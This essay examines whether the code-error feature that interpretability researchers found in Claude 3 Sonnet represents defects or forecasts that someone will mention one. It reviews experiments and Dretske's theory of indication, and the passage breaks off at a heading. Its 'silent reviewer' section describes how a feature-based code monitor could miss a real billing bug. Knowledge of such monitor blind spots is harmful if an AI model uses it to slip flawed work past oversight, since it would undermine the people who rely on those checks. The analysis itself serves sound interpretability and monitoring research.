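# Does a network feature represent a code defect or the likelihood that someone will mention one?

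## Two readings of a feature that fires on buggy code

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks do what they do by examining their internal activity. Much of the work consists of finding patterns inside a language model and giving each one a label. One such label is "code error". It belongs to a pattern that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and this Python function is one of the things that set it off:

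```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

The second line misspells `right`. Python accepts the definition, but a call such as `add(1, 2)` stops with an error because no variable named `rihgt` exists. The pattern becomes active at the misspelled name, so the label seems natural enough. But an error message or a colleague's correction often follows a mistake like this, and language models learn by predicting what text follows. The pattern might therefore represent the mistake, or it might represent how likely it is that somebody is about to mention one. Philosophers have long argued over what makes an internal state about one thing rather than something else that regularly accompanies it, and the code case is an example of their problem that is unusually easy to check.

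### Prediction, activations and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run it over a large amount of mostly human-written text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can produce more than a table of word frequencies. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking the frustration helps the model predict the customer's words. The same applies to code. After `add(1, 2)` in the record of a Python session, the next line is either `3` or an error message, and a model that doesn't detect the misspelling `rihgt` can't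 tell which.

The model computes in layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which you can picture as a point in a high-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers treat as one unit, and it is more active the further the activations extend along it. Individual neurons make poor units because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and its leading explanation, which is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This is possible as long as only a few features are active at a time.

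The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for pulling these directions apart. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token (never negative), and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both the squared error of the approximation and the total feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each token. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the approximations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. That leaves up to 35 per cent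 unexplained, which is one reason not to assume that every direction an autoencoder finds is a unit the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder learns features without being told what to look for. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, so "code error" began as a hypothesis. With a probe, the researcher picks a property first, collects examples with and without it (programs that run and programs that crash), and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. Probes are usually called *supervised* and sparse autoencoders *unsupervised*, as in the survey section of *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026). A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it, because probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

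Researchers use steering to test what a feature causes. They set the feature to a chosen value while the model runs and see how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

These tools can describe any feature by what activates it and by what its activity causes, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend using both descriptions where possible. For the bridge feature the two agree, because text about the bridge activates it and its activity produces text about the bridge. For a code-error feature they suggest different labels. Broken code activates the feature, which suggests that it represents a defect, but its activity makes error messages more likely, which suggests that it represents a forecast of an error message.

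### A state and its content

The word "feature" can cause confusion here. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a direction inside the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. A post on the LessWrong forum, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, compares the vehicle to the lines on a map and the content to the territory. If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, the code question is only about content, because people can agree on which direction in Claude 3 Sonnet they are discussing and still disagree about what it represents.

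Measuring the vehicle more exactly would not end that disagreement. The same post gives the example of a vision model that may represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things, and knowing precisely which neurons are involved doesn't tell us which. Correlation doesn't settle it either, because activity that correlates with dogs also correlates with fluffy-looking things. According to Williams and colleagues, a representation has the *function* of carrying information about something and guiding behaviour accordingly. This function sets a standard of correctness, so a representation can be wrong about its subject, whereas a mere correlate can only be weakly correlated with it.

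### What counts as a defect

Code has a defect if it raises an error when run, or if it fails a stated test. Anyone with the right interpreter can check either condition. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used the second condition in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They had a model solve Python problems that each came with three tests, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed all three.

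This is narrower than what programmers mean by a bug. It leaves out code that is slow or hard to read, and it gives a definite answer in some cases that are intuitively unclear. One of the examples that activate the Claude 3 Sonnet feature is the call `repeat("hello", -1)`, where `repeat` prints a message a given number of times. Templeton and colleagues class it as invalid input, but Python raises no error. The loop runs zero times and prints nothing, which is arguably the correct result. Unless someone has stated a test that rules out negative counts, the call has no defect in this sense.

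Philosophical examples about language models often involve things that are never in the model's input. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" puts the city's name in the input, but not the city. With `add`, the whole program is in the input. It is therefore partly true that a defect is simply a property of the input, like containing the letter *q*, and that this makes a feature's content easier to determine for code than for cities.

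Whether code is defective also depends on things outside its text. The line `print "hello"` runs under Python 2 and is a syntax error under Python 3. If an earlier line in the session had set `rihgt = 5`, then `add(1, 2)` would return 6 with no error, and whether 6 is wrong depends on what the function is for. The name `add` makes the purpose fairly obvious, but the purpose of most functions is less clear. A prompt sometimes includes tests, as Tahimic and Cheng's did, but ordinary code often has none. It also follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem that no method can determine from the text of every possible program whether it will raise an error, so a state that represents defects will be wrong about some of them.

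### Defect, mention or text cue

On the defect reading, the feature represents a defect in the code, so its activity on `add` is about the function failing when called.

On the mention reading, the feature represents how likely it is that a speaker will mention a defect later in the text. "Speaker" is meant broadly, so the mention could be a reviewer's comment, an assistant's offer to fix the spelling, or the message that the Python interpreter prints when the call fails.

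The text-cue reading, more deflationary than either, is that the feature represents only surface patterns that often occur with defects, such as a variable name that appears only once. Tahimic and Cheng interpret one of their own features in roughly this way, as an anomaly detector, after finding that it was tied to tokens such as `None`.

Defenders of both readings can agree that misspelled variables switch the feature on and that the feature raises the probability of an error message. The second fact fits the defect reading because a representation of a defect ought to have that effect in a machine that predicts text. They disagree about whether the feature represents the defect itself or the likelihood that someone will mention it.

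A mention of a defect may also be in the input already, which is different from a mention that the model predicts. Programmers write comments such as "FIXME: crashes on empty list", and they paste old error messages above the code that caused them. One snippet that Templeton and colleagues show strongly activating their feature contains a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`. If a feature responds to words like these, that counts towards the text-cue reading, because the mention reading concerns words that nobody has written yet. A mention can also remain in the input when another is unlikely. Once a reviewer has pointed out the typo in `add`, the programmer has fixed it and the conversation has moved on, the chance of another mention is almost nothing. So an experimenter who puts the word "bug" into a prompt and finds the feature active has not yet tested the mention reading.

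In some models, internal states do seem to represent text that does not exist yet. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line that would end in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found features in the open Qwen-3 models for a coming word such as "accountant" that led the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead. It may be missing in smaller models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the line-break effect in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. However, the available features were ones that write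 a rhyme word directly, so the search could have missed a plan stored in another form.

That negative result is less of a problem for the mention reading than it might appear. When the next line of a session will be an error message, the model only has to predict a few tokens ahead, which is what it is trained to do. Predicting a reviewer's remark two hundred lines later would require something closer to planning.

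Lindsey and colleagues also give an example that suggests how a defect feature and a mention feature could exist side by side. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one group of features related to capitals and another related to being about to *say* a capital. Suppressing the first group weakened the second. A model might likewise contain a feature for broken code that feeds a feature for saying that the code is broken. Researchers would then have to ask what each feature represents separately, and a label like "code error" would fit both.

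### Why ordinary text keeps the readings together

Defects cause people to mention them, which is the main reason the two readings are hard to tell apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 code snippets are defective, and that people remark on 180 of the defective ones and mistakenly complain about 8 of the 800 sound ones. A feature that is active on exactly the snippets that later draw a remark will match the presence of a defect in 972 of the 1,000 cases. Only the other 28 cases, which are the 20 unmentioned defects and the 8 mistaken complaints, can provide evidence to distinguish this feature from one that represents defects.

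Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, but this will seldom turn up those cases. Examples that researchers write by hand may be even worse, because a researcher who wants a clear case of a bug picks a blatant one, and blatant bugs are the ones people mention. Blatant bugs also tend to look odd on the page, so they don't rule out the text-cue reading either. Collecting more text of the same kind does not help much, because predicting remarks well requires picking up signs of defects, and representing defects is useful during training largely because it improves predictions of what people and interpreters write next.

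It does help to build cases in which the usual link between a defect and a mention of it fails. Sofroniew and colleagues faced a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions for emotions that were active on users' messages, but could not tell whether this activity reflected the user's feelings or the reply the model was preparing, because the two are alike in most conversations. So they wrote prompts in which the two should differ. In one, a user plans to save on a hotel by driving through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, and the fitting reply is alarm. Across these prompts, activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with activity at the last token before the reply (*r* = 0.11). Activity at that last token also predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59).

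The same directions carried different information at different places in the text. This complicates the code case too. A feature that fires both on the token `rihgt` and at the start of a reviewer's turn may need a different interpretation in each place, and averaging its activity over the whole prompt would obscure the difference.

### The silent reviewer

The choice between the readings matters most to someone who wants to use the feature. Tahimic and Cheng suggest that features of this kind could serve as error alarms, flagging generated code for a developer to check. In a hypothetical company, a language model writes most of the code, and a monitor holds back any change that activates a code-error feature. One change includes a payment calculation that charges customers for one day too many. The code is tidy and runs without an error, but it fails the test that the contract implies. The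 model's context also includes the last fifty reviews by the person who will review the change, all of which read "looks good to me".

If the feature represents defects and the model has detected this one, the monitor holds the change back. If the feature represents the likelihood of a mention, it should stay inactive, because the expected next remark is another "looks good to me", and the alarm fails in exactly the situation the company installed it for. A feature that represents text cues would probably stay inactive too, since nothing about the code looks odd. The company could have tested the alarm on thousands of real bug reports and seen excellent results without discovering this failure, because a bug report exists only where someone mentioned the defect.

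## What experiments on code-error features have found

The "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, numbered 1M/1013764, comes from the smallest of the three autoencoders, which has about a million features. Templeton and colleagues tested it on a handful of short prompts, first to find out what activates it and then what its activity causes. The code prompts are transcripts of terminal sessions, in which a person types something and the machine replies. When the code is broken, the reply is usually an error message, so these prompts provide little evidence about whether the feature represents the defect or the likelihood that it will be mentioned.

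### What activates the feature

The first prompt is the Python session in which `add` misspells `right` as `rihgt`. The feature is active almost continuously from the misspelling on. Templeton and colleagues put the same mistake into C and Scheme (a dialect of Lisp), and the feature was active there too. All three readings predict this, because the code is broken, the session is about to print an error, and a variable name that matches neither of the function's arguments is an easy pattern to detect.

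Next they put the same typo into English. A user asks for a simpler version of some walking directions, one of which is to "turn rihgt", and the feature does not activate. This rules out the simplest text-cue reading, that the feature responds to misspelt words wherever they appear, but not the subtler one that it responds to a name in code that nothing else in the code defines. The defect and mention readings both predict this result, the first because there is no code and the second because an assistant asked to simplify directions will do so and ignore the spelling. A request to proofread the directions would have been a harder test.

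The feature is also active on `1 / 0`, as every reading predicts. Python stops and reports an error when it runs this code, and a slash followed by a zero is a very simple text cue.

The call `repeat("hello", -1)` is more interesting because nothing goes wrong when it runs. If a defect is an error or a failed test, the defect reading predicts that the feature will be inactive. Since it is active, either the model made a mistake or the feature represents something broader, perhaps "input that this function wasn't meant for". The mention reading predicts activity only if the model expects a complaint instead of the usual prompt for the next command, as Claude may wrongly have done. The text-cue reading explains the activity most easily, since a negative number where a count belongs is an obvious cue. The model's next-token probabilities would help decide between these readings. If Claude expected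 an ordinary new prompt while the feature was active, the mention reading would be hard to defend.

Templeton and colleagues also looked through ordinary text for passages that activate the feature. They found array overflows, divisions by zero, strings added to integers, writes to a null pointer, assertions of falsehoods such as `1==2`, and programs that exit with a nonzero error code. Most of these are failures that a machine reports. The list does not include a function that runs without an error but returns the wrong answer, such as an `add` that subtracts. The defect reading predicts activity there, while the mention reading predicts very little, because Python would just print the wrong number. A script exits with a nonzero code to signal a failure to the system, and a correct script does this when it should, so the exit is not itself a defect. Under the defect reading, the feature's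 activity in that case is an error, but the other two readings can account for it.

Of the eight strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues print, six contain a name or marker that suggests an error: `thisFunctionCrashes`, `hahahaICrash`, `notAValidPythonModule`, `[[unsafe]]`, a file whose name begins with `macro-error` and a web address containing `wrong.host`. The people who wrote these snippets seem to have been breaking things on purpose, to show or test what happens. All three readings can explain why the feature is active here. On the text-cue reading, the words alone could be enough. On the mention reading, the feature is active because someone who writes such a snippet usually goes on to show the error. The excerpt with `thisFunctionCrashes` even breaks off at `stdin:`, which is how an error message begins in the language Lua. On the defect reading, the feature is active because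 most of this code does fail. The names and markers can't be the whole explanation, because the `rihgt` prompts contain none, but they make the strongest examples poor evidence for any one label.

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. For each of four other features, they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for how well the text fitted the label. Their evidence for the code-error label is instead the prompts and excerpts above. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after the text that activates them most strongly. Its main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The post roughly estimates that when this feature is active, its activation is strong enough to be about the bridge less than a tenth of the time. The post also asserts,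 without giving a count, that the code-error feature is active on many things that are not code errors. If so, anyone using the feature to detect errors would get false alarms at a low threshold and miss errors at a high one.

### Why the invented error message settles little

The best-known result comes from a steering experiment by Templeton and colleagues. They gave the model a correct version of `add`, followed by the call `add(1, 2)`, and set the code-error feature to three times its highest observed value. Instead of the answer, the model produced an error message. The message gave a false reason for the error, that Python cannot add an integer to an integer. It also referred to a file called `add.py`, although the prompt showed code typed directly into Python.

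A language model predicts the Python interpreter's error reports as text, just as it predicts what a reviewer or a novelist will write next. The interpreter is unusual only in being so reliable. It almost always reports an error when code raises one, and almost never does otherwise. In a Python session, "this code raises an error" and "an error report comes next" are therefore very nearly the same condition, so the model's prediction of an error report doesn't by itself show that it now took the code to be broken.

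All three readings predict the invented error message. If the feature represents a defect, raising it makes the later layers process the code as defective and predict what Python prints in such cases. If it represents a likely mention, raising it makes a mention likely, which in a Python session means an error report. If it represents a text cue, the later layers have learned that such cues come before errors. The experiment would better distinguish the first two readings if the text's author often left defects unmentioned, because raising a defect feature should then change the output much less than raising a mention feature.

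The message described a specific fault even though the prompt contained none. This suggests that the feature carries a general error signal and that other parts of the network supply the details. That signal could equally mean that something is broken or that a complaint is coming.

Templeton and colleagues also set the feature to minus five times its highest value on the version with the typo. The unsteered model correctly predicted Python's message that `rihgt` is not defined, but the steered model predicted `3`, the output of the function without the bug. This fits the defect reading, in which the model now processes the code as if it were correct, and the text-cue reading, in which the model no longer detects the suspicious name. It fits the mention reading almost as well, because with the error message suppressed, the model still has to put something after `add(1, 2)`, and `3` is the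 most likely continuation.

The last variation added an extra `>>>`, Python's prompt for a new command, and kept the feature strongly negative. The model then retyped the function with the name spelled correctly. The mention reading explains why no complaint appears, but not why the model retyped the function, because people mostly do that after they learn that it failed. The text-cue reading fits if the feature also affects which patterns the model writes, so that suppressing it keeps the odd name out. The defect reading doesn't fully explain the retyping either, because nobody needs to retype code that they think is sound. It fits better if the feature also affects the code that the model writes, so that a low value leads to code without errors.

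A neighbouring feature for unsafe code seems to make Claude write bugs. Setting it to five times its maximum led Claude to write a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. Because Claude wrote bugs rather than mentioning them, this kind of effect favours the view that the feature represents defects over the view that it represents the likelihood of someone mentioning one.

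I would not put much weight on the retyped function, though.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depended on small details of the prompt. An autoencoder feature's activation also never goes below zero by itself, so setting it to minus five times its maximum puts the network in a state it does not otherwise enter.

Another feature shows that Claude 3 Sonnet can track what code does as well as how it looks. The feature is active on the name `bar` if `bar` is a function that adds, or one that calls another function that adds, and inactive if `bar` multiplies. The call to `bar` looks the same whichever definition came before it, so a cue in the call itself can't explain the difference. When researchers forced the feature on for a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 instead of 2 as the output for 1 and 2, and described the function as returning the sum. A similar test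 of the code-error feature would put the misspelling in one function and measure the feature's activity when a second function calls it.

### Before any code exists

Tahimic and Cheng searched Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, for features that predict whether a program will be correct. They used a benchmark of 1,000 basic Python problems. Each prompt gave a description, three tests and the line `# Solution:`. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, then let the model write its solution and ran the tests. They used half of the problems to select features from all 26 layers, a tenth to set thresholds, and the rest to measure how well the features predicted correctness.

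The best feature for predicting failure had a precision of 0.703 (the share of its failure predictions that were right) and a recall of 0.985 (the share of failures that it caught). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.821. The best feature for predicting success had an F1 score of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng concluded that models represent incorrect code as an anomaly and have no matching representation of correctness.

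The numbers don't support that contrast. Gemma solved only 29.9 per cent of the problems, so predicting failure every time would give a precision of about 0.70 and a recall of 1. The table compares the features with this baseline, assuming the pass rate was about the same in the problems used for measurement.

| Prediction | F1 of the feature | F1 of always giving this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
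| Success, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Failure, instruction-tuned model | 0.772 | 0.762 |

The failure feature does no better than the blanket guess in the base model and barely better in the instruction-tuned one. A fairer measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Both of the base model's features reach about 0.6, where chance is 0.5, so they carry only a little information.

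Steering the model by adding a direction associated with correct solutions had modest success, repairing 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs but breaking 14.66 per cent of the right ones. Removing that direction broke 83.6 per cent of the right programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control direction, and the model often produced only comments or no output. The model probably needs that direction to write any code.

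Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the end of the prompt, which matters more for the question of content than any of these scores. There is no code yet at that point, so there is no defect for a feature to represent. The mention reading also fits badly, because the next thing in the text is a program and not a remark about one. The feature may instead represent a forecast of the model's own failure, or something about the program to come. The failure feature directly raises the probability of `None` and its variants, and a model that is about to return `None` is often about to fail.

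In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) found a much stronger signal at the same point in the text. A probe on Qwen3-4B, trained and tested on 444 programming-contest problems, predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass. Long problems tend to be hard, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842.

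However, length is only one sign of difficulty, and the problems ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may have detected that a problem was hard rather than that the model was going to get it wrong. One way to find out would be to check whether the probe predicts Qwen3-4B's failures better than those of another model of similar ability. Either signal would be useful for deciding which programs to check, but neither is about a bug in code that the model has read.

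### Code that is already written

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, compared buggy and patched versions of finished Java functions from three collections of 488, 90 and 162 bugs. They ran the functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, picked the autoencoder features whose activity differed most within pairs, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to tell buggy functions from patched ones.

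The best F1 scores using autoencoder features were 0.76, 0.89 and 0.67 on the three collections. These features scored higher than the simple classifiers that Melo and colleagues trained on weighted word counts, and higher than three larger networks they fine-tuned, GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT. But half of the functions are buggy, so calling every function buggy gives an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best score on the third collection. The 0.89 comes from the collection of 90 bugs, which leaves only about 36 functions for testing.

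The text-cue reading explains these results at least as well as the others. One feature that Melo and colleagues show responds to tokens in conditional expressions and comes from Gemma's first layer, where the network has done little to process context. They warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics, and cite evidence that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights yield features that look about as interpretable as those from trained networks.

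A second line of work looks for one direction in a model's activations that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a task together with a right or a wrong solution. They took the difference between the activations in each pair and found the main direction along which these differences varied. They then scored new solutions by how far their activations lay along it. In one task, the program should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but the wrong solution goes through the odd positions. CodeLlama 7B gave this wrong solution a higher probability than the right one, and its stated confidence was no higher for the right one, but the right one scored higher along the internal direction. Across the benchmarks, the direction also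 separated right from wrong solutions better than output probability or stated confidence did.

This result is hard to explain if everything in the network about correctness is a forecast of what someone will say, because the model's own statements should then be about as informative as its activations. However, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues read the activations at the end of a test prompt that finished with "The amount of correctness in the code is", just before a verdict. The direction may have reflected the verdict to come.

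A model's verdict on the same code can change a lot with the surrounding wording. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52.2 per cent of the vulnerable C and C++ samples and 49.4 per cent of the safe ones as vulnerable when the wording was neutral. With one positive framing, it flagged 10.6 and 6.9 per cent. The gap between vulnerable and safe code hardly changed, from 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points, so the framing affected how readily the model reported a problem and not how well it distinguished the two. A feature that represents the likelihood of a mention should therefore change with the framing, unlike one that represents the defect itself.

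Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, returned to the same four models and varied the method. They found a direction that tracks correctness even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. The prompt contained only the task and the code, and the direction was the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect code. With activations averaged over the whole response, it picked the right solution out of four in 71 to 77 per cent of cases on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external libraries. This makes it less likely that the direction only represents a judgement the model is preparing to state. On HumanEval, a benchmark of shorter self-contained problems, using the last token's activations worked better than averaging.

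A more serious problem is that the two solutions in each original pair can differ in style, length and algorithm as well as in correctness, because the correct one is the benchmark's own and the incorrect one is a model's failed attempt. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made new pairs by changing one small thing in a correct solution, such as `==` to `!=`, and keeping the result only if it failed the tests. A direction from these pairs should be a purer measure of correctness.

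On BigCodeBench, this direction correctly separated 83.3 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, where chance is 50 per cent. But when it was used to pick the correct solution from four independent attempts, it was right only 19.6 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The direction from the original pairs was right 56.7 per cent of the time on the same tasks. Part of the drop came from choosing the wrong layer, but even the best layer reached only 36.8 per cent. The drop was much smaller on HumanEval, from 52.8 to 47.6 per cent.

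Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different ability from judging an independent attempt. The first direction may detect damage, meaning code that doesn't fit the code around it. They tried to rule out surface cues by having another model rewrite the faulty programs without changing how they fail, and the results hardly changed. This is evidence against cues such as variable names, but the first direction's failure on independent attempts suggests that it doesn't represent correctness either. The original direction's better score is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect the difference between a benchmark author's style and a model's.

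In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) moved from single functions to agents that edit real software over dozens of steps. They collected 22,714 runs by two open models and trained probes to tell whether the current program parses, passes its tests, fails fewer tests than at the start, or has broken something that used to work. The AUC for passing all tests reached 0.83. The probes did worst on the first layer and best on the middle ones, which would be surprising if individual tokens were enough to predict the answer. Other probes predicted the program's state after later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

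These agents run tests as they work, so the model's input often shows whether the code is failing. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting an old test report, which is a past mention of a defect. Silva and colleagues checked that probes trained on shuffled labels perform at chance, and they kept each task entirely in either the training or the test data. These checks show that the information is in the activations, but not whether it comes from the code or from the test reports. Probing runs in which the agent has not yet seen any test results would better distinguish the two.

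### Program states that no text reports

An older experiment avoided that difficulty by leaving the reports out of the training text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands, such as `move` and `turnRight`, steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the five grids that the program turns them into, but never a grid the program produces while it runs. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new tasks.

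Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote a program. The probes predicted the robot's position at that point in the program, the direction it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most powerful probe, a small neural network, scored 82.3 per cent, and a linear probe scored 63.2 per cent.

A high score could have come from the probe itself. The activations might contain only a record of the commands so far, and the probe might learn during its own training to work out where those commands lead. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. In a more drastic one, `turnRight` moves it forward and other commands change too. They re-ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to find the new robot states in the old activations.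 If the activations held only a record of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the original ones.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | Drastic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small network, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes did worse under the invented rules in every case, so the activations fit the real meaning of the commands better than the invented ones. The scores under the invented rules were still high, so the probes, especially the most powerful one, were computing much of the answer themselves. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that even a successful probe doesn't show whether the model's own later layers can recover the same information.

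The training text never mentions the robot's position halfway through a program, so the model can't have learned to represent it in order to predict such mentions. It presumably learned the position because it helps predict the next command. A model could represent defects for a similar reason, since they affect what a program prints and how people later edit it, even when nobody mentions them. But Jin and Rinard's training programs all did what they were supposed to do, so their model had no defects to represent.

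The same control would work for probes that predict whether code is correct. Researchers could relabel Python programs as if list indices started at 1 instead of 0. Some working programs would then count as broken, and some with off-by-one errors would count as correct. If a new probe learned these labels from the same activations as easily as the real ones, the original probe's success would be no evidence that the model itself distinguishes working programs from broken ones.

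## Dretske on what a state has the function to indicate

A probe that predicts defects from a network's activations shows that the activations depend on defects somehow. The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that content is built from this kind of dependence, and he worked out what else content requires in versions of his theory published in 1981, 1986 and 1988. He defined the theory's basic relation, indication, in terms of probabilities, so researchers can measure something close to it in a language model.

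### Indication

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state of type R indicates a condition of type C if and only if the probability of C is one, given that R occurs and that certain background conditions hold, which Dretske calls channel conditions. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where doorbells ring only when someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ring would no longer indicate a visitor.

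What a feature indicates depends on its surroundings in the same way. In terminal sessions where the interpreter reports every failure, a feature that is active only on code that fails indicates both the defect and the coming error report. If the same code goes to a reviewer who approves everything, the feature still indicates the defect but no longer indicates that someone will mention it.

A state can indicate something that didn't cause it, since the two may have a common cause. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a barometer, which depends on present atmospheric conditions and therefore, indirectly, on the coming weather. A defect can likewise cause both a feature's activity now and a reviewer's complaint later, so the feature can indicate either the defect or the complaint.

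Coincidence is not enough, however. Dretske says that if one telephone happens to ring whenever a stranger dials an unrelated number, the ringing carries no information about the stranger. Searching a large autoencoder for a "defect" feature can turn up such coincidences. Suppose a million features are each active on a random half of all code snippets. In a test set of 20 snippets, about one of those features will match the defect labels perfectly by luck. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof that larger models have more chance correlations of this kind. Testing the features on new snippets will expose most of these correlations.

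### Two features in an invented example

Suppose that half of all snippets are defective, and that somebody mentions a defect after 90 per cent of the defective snippets and 10 per cent of the sound ones. A "defect feature" matches the defect label 95 per cent of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with whether anyone makes a remark. A "mention feature" matches the presence of a remark 95 per cent of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with whether the code is defective. In 2,000 snippets, the expected counts are:

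| Snippets | Number | Defect feature active | Mention feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, mentioned | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Defective, not mentioned | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Sound, but someone complains | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Sound, no complaint | 900 | 45 | 45 |

The defect feature also matches the mention label on 1,720 of the 2,000 snippets, or 86 per cent. The mention feature scores the same on the defect labels. A researcher with only that score couldn't tell whether the feature was a mediocre detector of defects or a good detector of mentions.

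Communication theory measures the same overlap in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In this example, each label applies to half of the snippets and each feature is active on half of them, so a feature that disagrees with a label at rate *e* carries

*I* = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits about it. For the defect feature, *e* is 0.05 for defects and 0.14 for mentions, which gives about 0.71 bits about defects and 0.42 bits about mentions. The mention feature has the same two values the other way round.

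The defect feature carries information about mentions only because mentions are correlated with defects. Among defective snippets, it is active on 95 per cent of those that draw a remark (855 of 900) and 95 per cent of those that don't (95 of 100). Among sound snippets, both rates are 5 per cent. Someone who already knows whether the code is defective therefore learns nothing about mentions from this feature, but someone who already knows whether a remark follows still learns roughly 0.30 bits about the defect. For the mention feature, the two results swap. Dretske's 1981 definition allows this comparison because it makes the information in a signal relative to what the receiver already knows.

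The comparison works only if the model has access to something besides the defect that affects how likely a remark is. If nothing else mattered, the best possible forecast would be a 90 per cent chance of a remark for every defective snippet and a 10 per cent chance for every sound one. A feature representing that forecast would be high on exactly the defective snippets, so it would look like a defect feature under any conditioning. The mention feature in the table must depend on other clues, perhaps the reviewer's habits, because guessing from defects alone would match the mention label only 90 per cent of the time.

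A real feature's errors are also unlikely to be independent of whether people mention the defect. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 defects are blatant and 200 are subtle. People mention all of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, while a defect feature is active on all of the blatant ones and three quarters of the subtle ones. The feature is then active on 97 per cent of the mentioned defects but only 75 per cent of the unmentioned ones. It seems to track mentions, although its only fault is that it misses some subtle defects. The gap disappears if the researcher compares mentioned subtle defects only with unmentioned subtle ones.

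### Why indication leaves no room for error

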